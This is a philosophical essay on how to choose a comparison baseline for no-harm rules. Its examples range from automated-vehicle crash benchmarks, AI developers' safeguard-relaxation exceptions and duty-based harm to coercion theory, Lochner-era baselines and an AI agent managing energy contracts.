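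France requires large companies to publish a "vigilance plan" that identifies serious risks to people and the environment and sets out measures against them. Several associations and the City of Paris asked a court to order TotalEnergies to cut production or emissions along a specified path. In its judgment of 25 June 2026, the Paris Court of Justice (2026) records the company's reply that it doesn't control its customers' emissions, that no single company can stop global warming, and that the proposed measures would be ineffective.

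The court held that TotalEnergies's plan must cover scope 3 emissions. Debevoise's *French Duty of Vigilance Law* (2026) reports that the court gave the company six months to add those risks and measures to address them, and that the company has appealed. But the court refused to prescribe particular cuts. Verfassungsblog explains that the law requires reasonable measures rather than a set result, and that the company chooses the measures, subject to a judge's review of their adequacy. A court can therefore make a company account for its customers' emissions without first deciding how much a rival would sell in its place.

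### The human driver as the substitute

If an automated car were not on the road, a person would probably be driving instead. Comparing its crash rate with that of human drivers is therefore a replacement comparison, but the result depends on which drivers we choose.

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 uses two comparisons. It requires the government to publish principles for judging whether a vehicle can drive itself safely. Under section 2, these principles must aim to ensure that authorised vehicles are at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers" and that road safety in Great Britain is better with these vehicles than it would otherwise be.

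The second aim uses a replacement baseline. It compares the machine with the people who would otherwise be driving, including those who are drunk, tired or looking at a phone. The first aim leaves those drivers out and holds the machine to the standard that a human driver is supposed to meet, whether or not most drivers meet it. British law already treats driving as careless if it falls below what we would expect of a competent and careful driver.

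Suppose an automated system has 3 injury crashes per million miles. The other figures below are also invented.

| Human benchmark | Injury crashes per million miles | The automated system's rate | Difference over 100 million miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average driver | 4 | 25% lower | 100 fewer crashes |
| Careful and competent driver | 2 | 50% higher | 100 more crashes |

On the same record, the system passes the average-driver test but fails the careful-driver test. If it replaces average drivers, keeping it off the road until it meets the stricter standard leads to 100 more crashes for every 100 million miles it would have driven. But the drivers it replaces at first may not be average. If they are careful drivers, the roads become more dangerous even though the system crashes less often than the average driver. A robotaxi that mostly carries people home from bars might improve safety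 even if it were somewhat worse than the average driver.

Waymo, which runs robotaxis in several American cities, has published a comparison of real crashes. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025), whose authors include Waymo employees, covers trips with nobody at the wheel up to January 2025. Waymo's cars had 85% fewer crashes with suspected serious injuries than the human benchmark, and 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians. The benchmark uses crash reports and mileage for human-driven vehicles in the areas where Waymo operates, so it represents the ordinary mix of local drivers, not the careful and competent driver of the British Act.

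A more attentive benchmark driver can set a much higher standard for automated vehicles. In the simulation study *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System Using a Human Driver Behavior Reference Model in Reconstructed Fatal Collisions*, Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues (2022) reconstructed fatal crashes and replaced the driver who had to respond to someone else's mistake with either Waymo's software or a model of a sober human who never looks away from the danger. The model human avoided 62.5% of the collisions and Waymo's software avoided 75%.

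For every 100 such crashes the real drivers had, the attentive human would have had 37.5 and Waymo would have had 25. Waymo would therefore have had 75% fewer crashes than the real drivers but only a third fewer than the attentive human. A system that avoided half of the crashes would have done better than the real drivers but worse than the attentive human. Because the study starts from crashes that real people failed to avoid, it can't be used to find cases in which a human would have braked in time and the software would not.

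Such cases matter for a no-harm rule because the rule compares outcomes person by person. An 85% lower rate of serious crashes is strong evidence that the cars make the roads safer overall, but it doesn't show that a human driver would also have hit every pedestrian the cars hit.

The replacement baseline will also change as more automated cars come into use. Once a city has several robotaxi companies, the most likely substitute for one company's car is another's. The baseline would then become stricter without any change in the law, while the standard of a careful and competent human would stay the same.

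### A rival's release as a reason to relax a safeguard

AI developers publish safety policies that link a model's dangerous capabilities to the safeguards it must have before release. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, from April 2025, describes an exception. If another leading developer "releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, we may adjust our requirements". The company attached four conditions:

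- It must rigorously confirm that the risks have actually changed.
- It must publicly acknowledge the adjustment.
- It must judge that the adjustment doesn't "meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm".
- It must still keep its safeguards "at a level more protective".

The Preparedness Framework explains that the last condition requires OpenAI's safeguards to be more protective than the other developer's, to avoid a race to the bottom. OpenAI (2026) said in May that the framework "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks. That statement is about the framework as a whole and doesn't establish that this exception still has its 2025 wording.

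OpenAI's reason for the exception is that a rival's release can raise the risk to everyone and limit how much OpenAI's own safeguards can achieve. Anthropic gave a similar reason in the October 2024 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy. If another developer passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent protection, Anthropic might lower its own requirements because "the incremental increase in risk attributable to us would be small". It promised that if it did so, it would acknowledge the overall risk from AI systems, including its own, and press the US government to regulate.

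For example, suppose 100 people would use an OpenAI model to plan a serious attack if its safeguards were weak. Strong safeguards stop all of them from using that model, but 70 get the same help from the rival's system. Relaxing the safeguards would then let 30 more people get this help, compared with 100 more if the rival had released nothing. The rival's release reduces the benefit of OpenAI's safeguards but doesn't eliminate it.

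Under the third condition, OpenAI itself judges whether those 30 "meaningfully" increase the risk. To judge this well, it would need to know how many people would switch, how capable the rival's system is and whether that system is as easy to use. The US Bureau of Land Management failed to provide this kind of evidence about coal. Time pressure makes the problem worse, because a company is most tempted to invoke the exception just after a competitor's launch. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* noted that the new framework followed reports that OpenAI had significantly shortened its safety reviews.

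The exception drew criticism as soon as it appeared. Fortune (2025) lists it among the disputed parts of the framework and cites a statement by Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with extreme risks from AI. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* argues more broadly that the framework "isn't much of a commitment" because it leaves questions about the level of assurance open. The exception leaves still more open, because it depends on the company's own assessment of "meaningful" risk.

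The requirement to stay more protective than the rival is the most useful of the four limits because it stops two developers from repeatedly undercutting each other. But it also lets the least careful developer set the minimum for everybody. Suppose three developers have safeguards rated 9 out of 10, and one of them releases a dangerous system with safeguards rated 3. If the other two have the same exception and each judges its own added risk to be small, both can drop to 4. Each can truthfully say that it is safer than the worst developer and that it changed little by itself, although users now face three weakly protected systems instead of one.

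The result of the comparison can also change after OpenAI has used the exception. If the rival withdraws its system or improves its safeguards to 8, the 70 people in the earlier example can no longer get help there, and OpenAI's relaxed safeguards account for all 100. None of the four conditions requires OpenAI to restore its original requirements when that happens. A developer that wants its exception to follow the replacement comparison would need to add an expiry date or a duty to repeat the assessment whenever the rival's system changes.

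## Measuring against what the agent owed

Britain's standard of the careful and competent driver is a duty-based baseline, because it compares the machine with a driver who drives as they should. A no-harm rule can likewise compare any agent with one that does what it ought to do. This baseline is the main alternative to inaction, absence and replacement, and it is most attractive when an agent fails to do something it owed.

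Immerman uses the term "moral minimum" for doing one's duty and no more. Choking Phil falls short of it, giving him a kidney exceeds it, and nodding at him or ignoring him meets it exactly.

### Cases in its favour

Under the inaction baseline, an owner who neglects his dog does not harm it. The duty-based baseline counts the neglect as harm because an owner who met his obligations would have fed the dog.

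Richens and colleagues make the same point with golf clubs. If Alice decides not to give Bob her clubs, she doesn't harm him, because she owes him nothing. But if Alice is a clerk in a golf shop and Bob has already paid, the natural default action is to hand them over. With a utility of 1 for having clubs and 0 for having none, the harm from withholding them rises from 0 to 1, although Alice does the same thing each time.

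They also compare a doctor with a passer-by. Suppose clinical guidelines require treatment 1, which saves 60% of patients who would otherwise die. If a doctor fails to provide it and the patient dies, the default is treatment 1 and the harm is 0.6. If a passer-by with no duty of care leaves the same patient untreated, the default is no treatment and the harm is zero.

Beckers and colleagues mention someone who promises to water a neighbour's plants and doesn't. Their definition can count this as harm because it lets a failure to act count as a cause. But the plants would also have lived if any stranger in the street had watered them. If the default is the utility of having living plants, every stranger harmed the neighbour too. To single out the person who promised, the rule needs a separate default action for each agent, based on what that agent owed.

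The legal philosopher Joel Feinberg describes a negligent doctor who improves a patient's condition, but by less than she should have. Suppose the patient's health rises from 40 to 60, and proper treatment would have raised it to 80. Feinberg considers this a harm, and acknowledges that the outcome must be compared with what would have happened had the doctor done what she should have. Perry (2003), in *Harm, History, and Counterfactuals*, replies that the doctor merely failed to confer a benefit, and that her duty to confer it doesn't make the failure a harm. If Perry is right about what "harm" means, a no-harm rule permits the negligent treatment and some other rule has to forbid it.

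### Starting the comparison earlier

A descriptive baseline can give a similar answer if it begins before the agent took on the duty. If the agent had not promised to water the plants, the neighbour would probably have asked someone else. Perry, who thinks harm always involves becoming worse off over time, accepts that breaking a duty can harm someone who relied on it to her detriment.

For the golf shop, suppose Bob paid $200 for clubs that are worth $300 to him.

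| Comparison | What Bob would have | Harm of keeping the clubs |
|---|---|---|
| The clerk does nothing from now on | Neither clubs nor money | $0 |
| The shop never took the payment | $200 | $200 |
| The clerk hands over the clubs | Clubs worth $300 | $300 |

Starting the comparison earlier counts the loss of Bob's money as harm, but not the loss of the $100 he expected to gain from the deal. Perry holds that disappointing a contractual expectation violates a right but does not necessarily harm anyone, so only that $100 depends on duty.

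Setting the baseline before the adoption can also fail completely. Suppose the neglected dog came from a shelter that would have put it down. If its life with the owner is miserable but slightly better than death, the owner has benefited it compared with never adopting it. Only the duty-based baseline counts the neglect as harm here.

### Euthanasia as a dispute about the default

People disagree about whether a doctor who ends the life of a patient in great pain does harm. Beckers and colleagues treat this as a disagreement about the appropriate default. It can arise even if everyone agrees about the patient's welfare. To illustrate with invented figures, dying now has a value of 0.3 for the patient.

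| What the doctor owed the patient | Value of that outcome | Verdict on euthanasia |
|---|---|---|
| To continue the present treatment, despite the pain | 0.1 | Benefit of 0.2 |
| To grant the patient's request to die | 0.3 | No harm |
| To provide better pain relief | 0.5 | Harm of 0.2 |

If we use the middle column as the default utility, the definition by Beckers and colleagues also gives harm only in the last row, provided better pain relief was available. But some people disagree about the welfare figures, and anyone who values continued life in pain at 0.4 will find a harm of 0.1 in the first row.

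Beckers and colleagues describe a similar dispute about software that looks for tumours in brain scans. The software is more accurate overall than human doctors, but it misses an operable tumour and the patient dies. The family and the hospital agree that a human would probably have found it. The family compares the death with what would have happened if a human had made the diagnosis. The hospital replies that using the software was the best policy, so the comparison should include only outcomes that could have occurred under that policy. In terms of duty, they disagree about whether the hospital owed this patient a correct reading or only the most reliable method, and the formal definition locates that disagreement precisely but doesn't settle it.

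### Nozick on threats and offers

The philosopher Robert Nozick faced the same choice of baseline in a 1969 essay on coercion. Threats and offers can both take the form "I will do this if and only if you do that." Nozick distinguishes them by asking whether the proposal makes the recipient worse off than in the normal or expected course of events. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on coercion, a robber makes a threat because people can normally keep their valuables without being hurt, while a travel agent makes an offer because people don't normally get free holidays.

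"Expected" can mean what we predict or what we have a right to demand. In Nozick's example, a slave owner who beats his slave every day proposes to skip today's beating if the slave does an unpleasant task. If a beating lowers the slave's welfare by 10 units, refusing leaves him at −10. That is no worse than a normal day, so the proposal is an offer compared with the predicted course of events. But morally nobody should beat him at all, which would leave him at 0, so the proposal is a threat compared with the required course of events. Nozick thinks the moral comparison is the right one here.

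Zimmerman (1981) explains in *Coercive Wage Offers* that Nozick reaches the opposite conclusion about a drug dealer. The dealer usually sells an addict a dose for $20 but now demands a disagreeable task as well. If the dealer morally ought to supply no drugs, the proposal is an offer compared with what he ought to do. Nozick nevertheless suggests that it is a threat, because the relevant comparison is the addict's usual purchase. When the two baselines give different results, he uses the one that the recipient prefers.

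This tie-breaker works badly in a no-harm rule. If the dealer stops dealing, the addict is worse off than in the course of events he prefers, so the rule forbids the dealer to stop. The philosopher Michael Gorr would let the recipient's preferences control the comparison in every case. The Stanford entry objects that customers would prefer free electricity, so on his view a power company that cuts off people who don't pay would be coercing them.

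Zimmerman wants a baseline with no moral content. He argues that coercion seems wrong because it takes away freedom, and that a moral baseline loses this explanation. A moral baseline also requires people to decide whether the economic system is just before they can decide whether a wage bargain is coercive, and by then the question of coercion hardly matters. He instead compares the recipient's situation with one in which the proposer had not interfered. Suppose an employer offers a destitute islander a tiny wage while preventing anyone from building a boat to leave. The wage is better than destitution, but the islander might do better if she could reach the mainland. Like the comparison with a shop that never took Bob's money, this comparison works only if the agent helped to create the person's predicament.

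### When duty requires an injury

Immerman's main objection to the moral minimum is a case in which a parent is walking with a toddler and an angry dog is about to attack. The parent can stop the dog only by throwing a rock, which injures its shoulder. Because the parent had a duty to throw the rock, the actual outcome is the same as the baseline, and the harm is zero under the moral minimum. Immerman thinks the parent clearly harmed the dog, and adds that "I was just doing what I was supposed to" sounds like an excuse for a harm, not a denial of it.

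This is a strong objection to a definition of harm but a weaker one to a rule. A rule with the inaction baseline forbids the parent to throw the rock, whereas one with the duty-based baseline correctly permits it. But the duty-based baseline leaves out whatever part of the dog's injury the duty allowed. Suppose a small rock would have stopped the dog and reduced its welfare by 20 units, but the parent throws a large one that reduces it by 50. If the duty was to use no more force than necessary, the harm is 30. The other 20 units don't count, even though they may matter later in deciding who pays the vet.

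Theories of coercion have a similar difficulty. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on coercion, the philosopher Alan Wertheimer counts a proposal as a threat if it would leave the recipient worse off than they ought to be. Theories of this kind have trouble explaining justified coercion, such as law enforcement. If a burglar ought to be in prison, arresting him wouldn't leave him worse off than he ought to be, so warning him of arrest wouldn't count as a threat. The entry's *Notes to Coercion* reports, however, that Wertheimer accepts several baselines and chooses between them according to what is at issue.

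Immerman also describes a man who promises his spouse that he will do something nice for his in-laws and falls a little short. If he promised 10 units of benefit and provided 8, the duty-based baseline counts a harm of 2 to the in-laws, although he helped them. He made the promise to his spouse, whereas the clerk in the golf shop owed the clubs to Bob himself. A rule could exclude the in-laws case by counting only duties owed to the person whose welfare it measures.

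But that restriction changes the verdict on the dog. The parent had a duty to the child to throw the rock, and presumably the parent's duty to the dog, if any, was not to injure it. The rule would then count the injury as harm and would need a separate exception for defending others. Whoever writes the rule has to choose between weighing all the agent's duties first, which fails to count some injuries as harm, and considering each party's claims separately, which requires a list of exceptions.

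### The circularity objection

A rule meant to establish what agents owe can't take their duties as an input. Suppose "do no harm" is the only basic duty, and we want to know whether it forbids choking Phil. The answer will match whatever we already assumed about choking him. If we assume that it is wrong, an agent doing its duty would have left him alone, so choking him is a harm and the rule forbids it. If we assume that it is permissible, an agent can choke him and still do everything it owes, so choking him is no harm and the rule permits it.

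Immerman doesn't think circularity necessarily defeats the moral minimum, since not every use of the concept of harm requires a definition free of morality. But a no-harm rule that is supposed to be fundamental does require one, so circularity defeats it.

Zimmerman recounts an older dispute about omissions that raises the same problem. Eric D'Arcy held that an event is a consequence of someone's failure to act only if people in that position ordinarily do the act or ought to do it. John Harris replied with the case of a drunk man lying face down in a puddle, whom a bystander could easily save. In Harris's view, the bystander has a duty to save him *because* he will otherwise die, so the duty can't be what makes his death a consequence of the bystander's failure to act. If Harris is right, a duty-based baseline often reverses the order of explanation.

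### Petersen's dilemma

The harm principle, the view that the state may use criminal law to prevent harm to others, faces a related problem. Petersen (2020), in *Harm and Criminalization*, considers the counterfactual baseline better than its rivals, but this baseline counts too much as harm. Under it, if you give 5% of your salary to charity and would otherwise have given 6%, you have harmed the people who would have received the rest. Nobody wants to make that a crime, so defenders of the principle usually limit it to *wrongful* harm. But they need a moral theory to identify which harms are wrongful, and Petersen argues that this theory can then be used to determine what to criminalise without any harm principle.

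Defenders therefore face a dilemma. The counterfactual baseline makes the harm principle unnecessary, but Petersen thinks it is difficult to find another baseline. The duty-based baseline does not resolve this, because it brings in the moral theory earlier, as part of the definition of harm.

The duties also determine how much the harm principle covers. Tahzib, in *What is the explanatory role of the harm principle*, quotes the legal philosopher Joseph Raz, who holds that we can harm someone "by denying him what is due to him". Raz thinks governments owe people an adequate range of valuable options, so a government that fails to provide them does harm. If governments have that duty, a principle that many people use to limit the state supports a much more active one.

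Petersen's argument is strongest against someone who already has a complete moral theory. A hospital or regulator doesn't have one that everyone accepts, so it may still find a no-harm rule useful. But for the same reason, it can't expect people to agree on what "wrongful" means in the rule, so it needs a narrower source of duties.

### Borrowing duties from elsewhere

A rule can avoid the circle by using duties that don't depend on a prior judgement about harm. The clerk's duty comes from a sale, and the neighbour's comes from a promise. The no-harm rule still adds something, because it separates breaches that harm someone from breaches that don't. If it rains all week, the neighbour who forgot to water the plants has broken a promise but done no harm.

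A no-harm rule can rely on a duty borrowed from another source if that source settles the duty before the agent acts, doesn't define it in terms of harm, and is specific enough for an investigator to work out what would have happened if the agent had complied. The examples below are invented.

| Source of the duty | Where it is enough | Where it only moves the problem |
|---|---|---|
| Contract | A courier must deliver medicine by noon | The contract says nothing about a pedestrian on the courier's route |
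| Professional standard | A nurse must check a patient's allergies before giving a drug | The standard requires only "reasonable care to avoid harm" |
| Assigned role | A lifeguard must watch the pool and attempt rescues | The employer defines the role so narrowly that nobody has to attempt a rescue |

Custom is a less reliable guide to what the agent owed. Beckers and colleagues imagine Batman as a professional golfer who has bought his caddy, Robin, a set of clubs at the start of every season. They find it plausible that the default is for Robin to receive clubs again, so Batman harms him by stopping. Under a rule that counts only contractual duties, stopping would not be a harm. Including custom protects people who depend on a regular benefit, but it also gives agents a reason not to start providing one.

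The agent must also be able to have duties. Immerman notes that a falling branch can injure someone but can't do the moral minimum. If software can't have duties either, the rule has to measure the software's effects against what its developer or operator owed.

The most serious risk is that the outside source of duties is unjust. If a rule's duties come from a legal system that permits slavery, Nozick's slave owner owes his slave nothing, and the rule doesn't count the daily beating as harm. The inaction baseline counts it as harm whatever the law permits. The rule's writer can therefore restrict outside duties to adding things the agent must do, such as feeding the dog or handing over the clubs, and still compare attacks with leaving the victim alone. The parent who throws the rock would then need an explicit exception.

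## Who chooses the baseline, and how the choice can be checked

A rule-writer who compares attacks with inaction but compares neglect with a borrowed duty has chosen two baselines and may have to defend both. Some philosophers think no baseline is correct in itself, because the meaning of "harm" doesn't include a fixed comparison.

### Harm as a matter of conversation

Norcross holds that the basic moral facts about harm are all comparisons. An act leaves someone worse off than one alternative would have and better off than another, and there is no further fact about whether it harmed them. When people say that an act harmed someone, they are comparing it with whichever alternative is appropriate in their conversation. Philosophers call this view *contextualism*.

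Eggleston quotes an example in which Norcross imagines that his father's will leaves him half of an estate. Without a will he would have inherited everything, but he has been an undutiful son and deserves nothing. Suppose the estate is worth $100,000. Two groups of people could agree on all the sums but use different baselines. People discussing his plans to invest the whole sum will compare the will with no will, so they can truly say that his father harmed him by $50,000. People discussing his conduct will compare it with a will that leaves him out, so they can truly say that his father benefited him by $50,000.

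Eggleston objects that this allows someone to say, "Yesterday I called the act harmful, and that was true, but the act was not harmful," which he thinks sounds plainly false. Norcross replies that it sounds false only if we confuse the words someone used with the claim they made. A person who said "it happened here" in another town spoke truly, even though it didn't happen where we are now.

Eggleston also finds it odd that someone could know everything about an act and its effects and still need to know what was said in yesterday's conversation to tell whether an accusation made in it was true. Norcross answers that the truth of other statements also depends on the conversation, as when a politician tells two different audiences that "my proposal is popular". He adds that such doubts would be rare. If he pokes Eggleston in the eye with a sharp stick, people discussing it will almost always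 compare the poke with something better for Eggleston.

Eggleston's most general objection is that ordinary speakers don't think "harm" works like "here", and that they are unlikely to be wrong about the basic meaning of such a familiar word. Norcross replies that people once took the standards for "polite" and "sacrilegious" to be universal. He also points out that philosophers disagree so much about harm that any account, including Eggleston's, implies that most people misunderstand the word.

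These are good replies about language. But in the easy cases, such as the sharp stick, every baseline gives the same answer. People need a written rule for cases like the will.

### What makes an alternative appropriate?

Walter Sinnott-Armstrong agrees with Norcross that the basic facts are comparisons. He objects that Norcross never explains what makes one alternative appropriate and another not. They discuss a rescuer who saves nine of the ten people in a burning building, at growing risk to herself. This is good compared with saving eight and bad compared with saving ten. To know whether it was simply "good", we need to know which comparison applies, and Sinnott-Armstrong finds a problem with each way of deciding:

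- If it depends on what the speakers have in mind, a defence lawyer can improve a murder by mentioning that his client killed three people when he could have killed five.
- If it depends on what people normally do, lazy firefighters lower the standard for everyone.
- If it depends on the norms of an institution, a violent gang can set the standard for its own members.
- If it depends on which alternatives people morally ought to consider, the account is circular.

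The speaker and the audience may also have different alternatives in mind, and a blog post can have many audiences.

Sinnott-Armstrong proposes *contrastivism* instead. He thinks we should call saving nine good compared with saving eight and bad compared with saving ten, and suspend judgement about whether it was good without qualification. If a donor asks whether to give $1,000, the contrastivist answers that she should give it rather than $100 but not rather than $10,000. He expects this answer to disappoint the donor but thinks it is still useful, because placing an act on a scale helps people decide how strongly to praise or criticise it.

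In his 2025 reply, Norcross treats disagreement about the standard as a normal part of conversation. Two people may disagree about whether LeBron James is tall for a basketball player because they expect different minimum heights. Each can be right by their own standard, and nobody has to settle which standard is correct. He also says that context determines a single option as the minimum, not a set of alternatives. He considers his view close to the one that uses a set, but prefers his own because what a speaker can convey depends partly on expectations shared with the audience. He still gives no general guidelines for identifying the appropriate option.

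### Why someone has to fix the comparison

People who misunderstand each other can explain what they meant, but a binding rule also applies to people who took no part in the conversation. If the rule's baseline changed with the context, an act could comply with the rule in a company's planning meeting and break it in court, with no change in the facts. Contrastivism avoids this inconsistency only by giving no overall verdict.

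Both views support writing the comparison into the rule. Norcross and Sinnott-Armstrong could both assess the claim that a company left a customer worse off than if it had not touched the account. Richens et al. and Beckers et al. likewise expect whoever applies their definitions to supply the default.

None of these authors works out who should make the choice. The comparison below is an inference from the cases already described.

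| Who chooses | Reason to let them | Reason not to |
|---|---|---|
| The rule's author | Chooses before knowing who will gain in a particular case | Can't foresee every case, and may be writing the rule for their own organisation |
| The agent | Knows its options and plans best | Gains from a low baseline |
| The person affected | Knows what they relied on and what matters to them | Gains from a high baseline, and could call every refused favour a harm |
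| A court or regulator | Can hear both sides and examine evidence | Often decides after the event, when the agent can no longer adjust |

It is probably best for the rule's author to choose the kind of baseline, for someone independent of the agent to estimate how people would have fared under it, and for a court or regulator to settle disputes. The person affected should have a say in what counts as being well off, but not in the choice of baseline.

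### Choosing a baseline for each act

Suppose a company operates a dam upstream of a farm. The table shows the farmer's welfare, on an invented scale from 0 to 100, after three of the company's acts and under three baselines. Inaction means the company leaves the gates as they are, absence means there is no dam, and replacement means the most likely rival runs the dam.

| Act | Actual welfare | Inaction | Absence | Replacement |
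|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opens the gates in a storm and floods the fields | 40 | 20 | 60 | 50 |
| Holds back water in a drought | 50 | 70 | 30 | 60 |
| Drains the reservoir for repairs and kills the fish | 45 | 65 | 80 | 35 |

If we use the same baseline for all three acts, a no-harm rule forbids two of them, whichever baseline we choose. But if the company can choose a different baseline for each act, the rule permits all three. The company explains that the dam would otherwise have overflowed in the storm, that the river would have run dry in the drought without a dam, and that its rival would have drained the reservoir more carelessly. All of these statements are true, so an investigator who looks at only one decision may see nothing wrong.

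An agent that can choose its own baseline breaks the rule only if someone ends up below the lowest one available. Adding another baseline can lower that minimum but never raise it. Suppose a harmful act has a 30% chance of passing on any one baseline. If there are five baselines and the chances are independent, the act passes on at least one with probability 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83%. If the list includes the nearest-alternative baseline, the agent can excuse any act by claiming that it would otherwise have done something worse.

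### Keeping the baseline but biasing the estimate

A company held to one baseline can't switch to another, but it can still bias the estimate of what would have happened under that baseline. In the storm example, suppose the baseline is inaction and nobody knows whether the dam would have overflowed. The farmer's welfare would have been 20 with an overflow and 70 without one. If the probability of an overflow is *q*, his expected welfare under inaction is 70 − 50*q*, which equals his actual welfare of 40 when *q* is 0.6.

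An engineer who puts *q* at 0.5 finds that opening the gates made the farmer 5 units worse off on average. The company puts *q* at 0.7 and finds that opening them made him 5 units better off. Nobody can tell from this storm who was right, because the company opened the gates. Investigators could compare the company's forecasts with what happened in storms when it left the gates closed. But if it opens them whenever it forecasts an overflow, investigators will have few storms they can use to test its forecasts.

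Medical trials can allow just as much latitude in reporting harm. The manufacturer of treatment 2 could report an expected harm of zero without contradicting any survival rate, even if the true figure was 0.10.

The list of options also affects the result. In the case of the car that steers Bob into a safety fence, the verdict on strict harm depends on whether alerting him counts as an option. A manufacturer that designs the options therefore controls part of the comparison. A modeller who chooses which causal paths to count has similar control, and Beckers and colleagues ask for a more principled way to make that choice.

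### Existing arrangements as a baseline

In "Lochner's Legacy", a 1987 article about the US Supreme Court, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued that leaving things as they are is also a choice. In *Lochner v. New York* (1905), the Court struck down a limit on bakers' working hours. Over the next three decades it also struck down minimum-wage laws and other measures to protect workers.

*Lochner's Legacy's Legacy* (Bernstein, 2003) explains Sunstein's argument that the Court's main error was its choice of baseline, rather than excessive judicial activism. The Court treated the market under the common law, the body of law that judges develop through their decisions, as part of nature and measured legislation against it. But people made the common law, so a judge who uses it as the baseline for new laws has already taken a position.

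Suppose a law raises a worker's wage from $10 an hour to $14. The law takes $4 an hour from the employer if the baseline is $10, but an employer who pays $10 deprives the worker of $4 an hour if the baseline is $14. By Sunstein's argument, the $10 baseline needs a defence as much as the $14 baseline does, because property and contract law helped produce the $10 wage.

Bernstein examines the historical claims in Sunstein's article "Lochner's Legacy". In *Reply: Lochnering*, Sunstein (2003) calls Bernstein's work an extremely valuable addition and says that his own article was not legal history. He still sees a close connection between the Court's narrow view of the government's powers and its use of common-law baselines. The general point about baselines doesn't depend on what the judges of that period believed.

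The same point applies to the inaction baseline. Suppose the dam company has diverted half the river for thirty years. If "doing nothing" means leaving the gates as they are, the farmer's dry fields don't count as harm, and a regulator who orders the company to release the water harms the company. If the baseline is a river without a dam, the company harms the farmer every day. Sunstein's argument doesn't establish which baseline is right, but it means the rule-writer can't defend the first one merely by calling it neutral.

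### Safeguards on a single baseline

The following recommendations are inferences from the arguments and court cases above, and none of the cited authors has endorsed them.

The agent should declare its baseline before it acts, and the declaration has to cover a whole class of acts. If the dam company can declare a new baseline just before each decision, all three of its acts can still pass the rule, whereas only one passes if it has to declare a single baseline for all its decisions about water. The agent should also declare what it does while idle, when the comparison starts and which options it had.

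A declared baseline is rigid, so one that works in ordinary weather may give absurd results in an emergency that nobody foresaw. The rule could allow amendments that apply only to later acts. A regulator should also approve the baseline, since the company will prefer the one that excuses most of its business.

**Someone else should estimate what would have happened.** This removes the company's control over *q*, but an outsider usually knows less. Suppose an independent hydrologist can say only that *q* was between 0.4 and 0.8. The farmer's average welfare under inaction would then have been between 50 and 30, so opening the gates could have been anything from a harm of 10 to a benefit of 10. An outside estimate also takes time, which a dam operator doesn't have during a storm. The outsider could instead approve the forecasting model in advance and check later that the company used it. If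 the company supplies all the data or chooses who does the estimate, much of the bias may return.

**Anyone who claims that a substitute would have taken the agent's place should have to prove it.** The New South Wales court did something close to this when it refused to assume that foreign mines would replace Rocky Hill. In the replacement formula, *p*, the chance of a substitute, would be set at zero until someone produced evidence for a higher figure, which gives the agent a reason to collect that evidence.

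This safeguard will sometimes forbid acts that make little difference. Suppose an agent causes a loss of 100, and an equally harmful substitute was 90% likely to have acted in its place. The agent's expected harm is only 10, but if it can't prove how likely the substitute was, it has to answer for the full 100. The burden can also fall on the person affected. Patients who say that a hospital passed over a better surgeon also rely on a substitute, and they would need a right to see the applications, which the hospital holds.

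### Using several baselines at once

A rule could also use several baselines, and forbid an act that does harm on *any* of them or only an act that does harm on *every* one. The two drugs described by Richens and colleagues show how different these rules are. The table gives the expected harm of each option, with each of the others as the default. It omits comparisons of an option with itself, which always give zero.

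| Option | Harm against no treatment | Harm against treatment 1 | Harm against treatment 2 | Forbidden if harmful on any baseline? | Forbidden only if harmful on every baseline? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No treatment | – | 0.30 | 0.40 | Yes | Yes |
| Treatment 1 | 0 | – | 0.16 | Yes | No |
| Treatment 2 | 0.10 | 0.16 | – | Yes | Yes |

The "any" rule forbids all three options, so the doctor can't comply. The "every" rule permits only treatment 1, the drug that never kills a patient who would have recovered untreated. But if treatment 1 killed even one such patient in a thousand, the "every" rule would also forbid all three options, unless it ignored very small harms. And if the rule counted the comparison of each option with itself, it would permit everything. Such a comparison could easily slip in, since a hospital that already uses treatment 2 might list "our usual treatment" as one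 of the baselines, and treatment 2 would then always pass.

Richens and colleagues mention a related measure that avoids choosing a default by taking the *highest* harm that an action does on any default. They find this undesirable in all the examples they explore, and the table shows why. Treatments 1 and 2 both score 0.16, so the measure doesn't distinguish a drug that fails to save some patients from one that kills patients who would have lived without it.

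Richens and colleagues make a similar criticism of the quantitative definition by Beckers and colleagues, which compares each patient's outcome with the best option for that patient. Both drugs score 0.16 on that definition too. Richens and colleagues accept that this comparison may suit a doctor who can predict how each patient will respond, since we might expect that doctor always to choose the best treatment.

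Combining baselines still leaves the problem of who chooses. The "every" rule gives the same verdicts as letting the agent pick a baseline for each act, and the "any" rule the same verdicts as letting the person affected pick. For the dam company, the "every" rule permits all three acts and the "any" rule forbids all three. Whoever writes the list of baselines also has great power, because one very low baseline makes the "every" rule useless and one very high baseline makes the "any" rule impossible to obey.

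A more practical use of several baselines is to decide which acts need review. This is also an inference, not a proposal from the literature. The rule would forbid acts that do harm on every listed baseline and permit acts that do harm on none. A reviewer would judge the rest by the declared baseline and consider whether the case called for an exception. The drawback is the number of reviews, since all three of the dam company's acts would need one. In an emergency, the agent would have to follow the declared baseline, and the review would come afterwards.

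### When designers, operators and users disagree

Several parties may want to set the default for an AI agent. Suppose a developer trains an agent and an energy company uses it to manage customers' contracts. The agent moves a customer to a plan that costs $1,250 a year (an invented figure).

| Who sets the default | What happens instead | Annual cost | Verdict on the switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer | The agent leaves the contract alone | $1,200 | Harm of $50 |
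| The energy company | The sales clerk whom the agent replaced chooses the plan | $1,300 | Benefit of $50 |
| The customer | The agent finds the cheapest suitable plan | $1,100 | Harm of $150 |

The company's default baseline is lenient because its clerks earned commission on expensive plans. The worse the company treated customers before, the more its agent can now charge them without it counting as harm.

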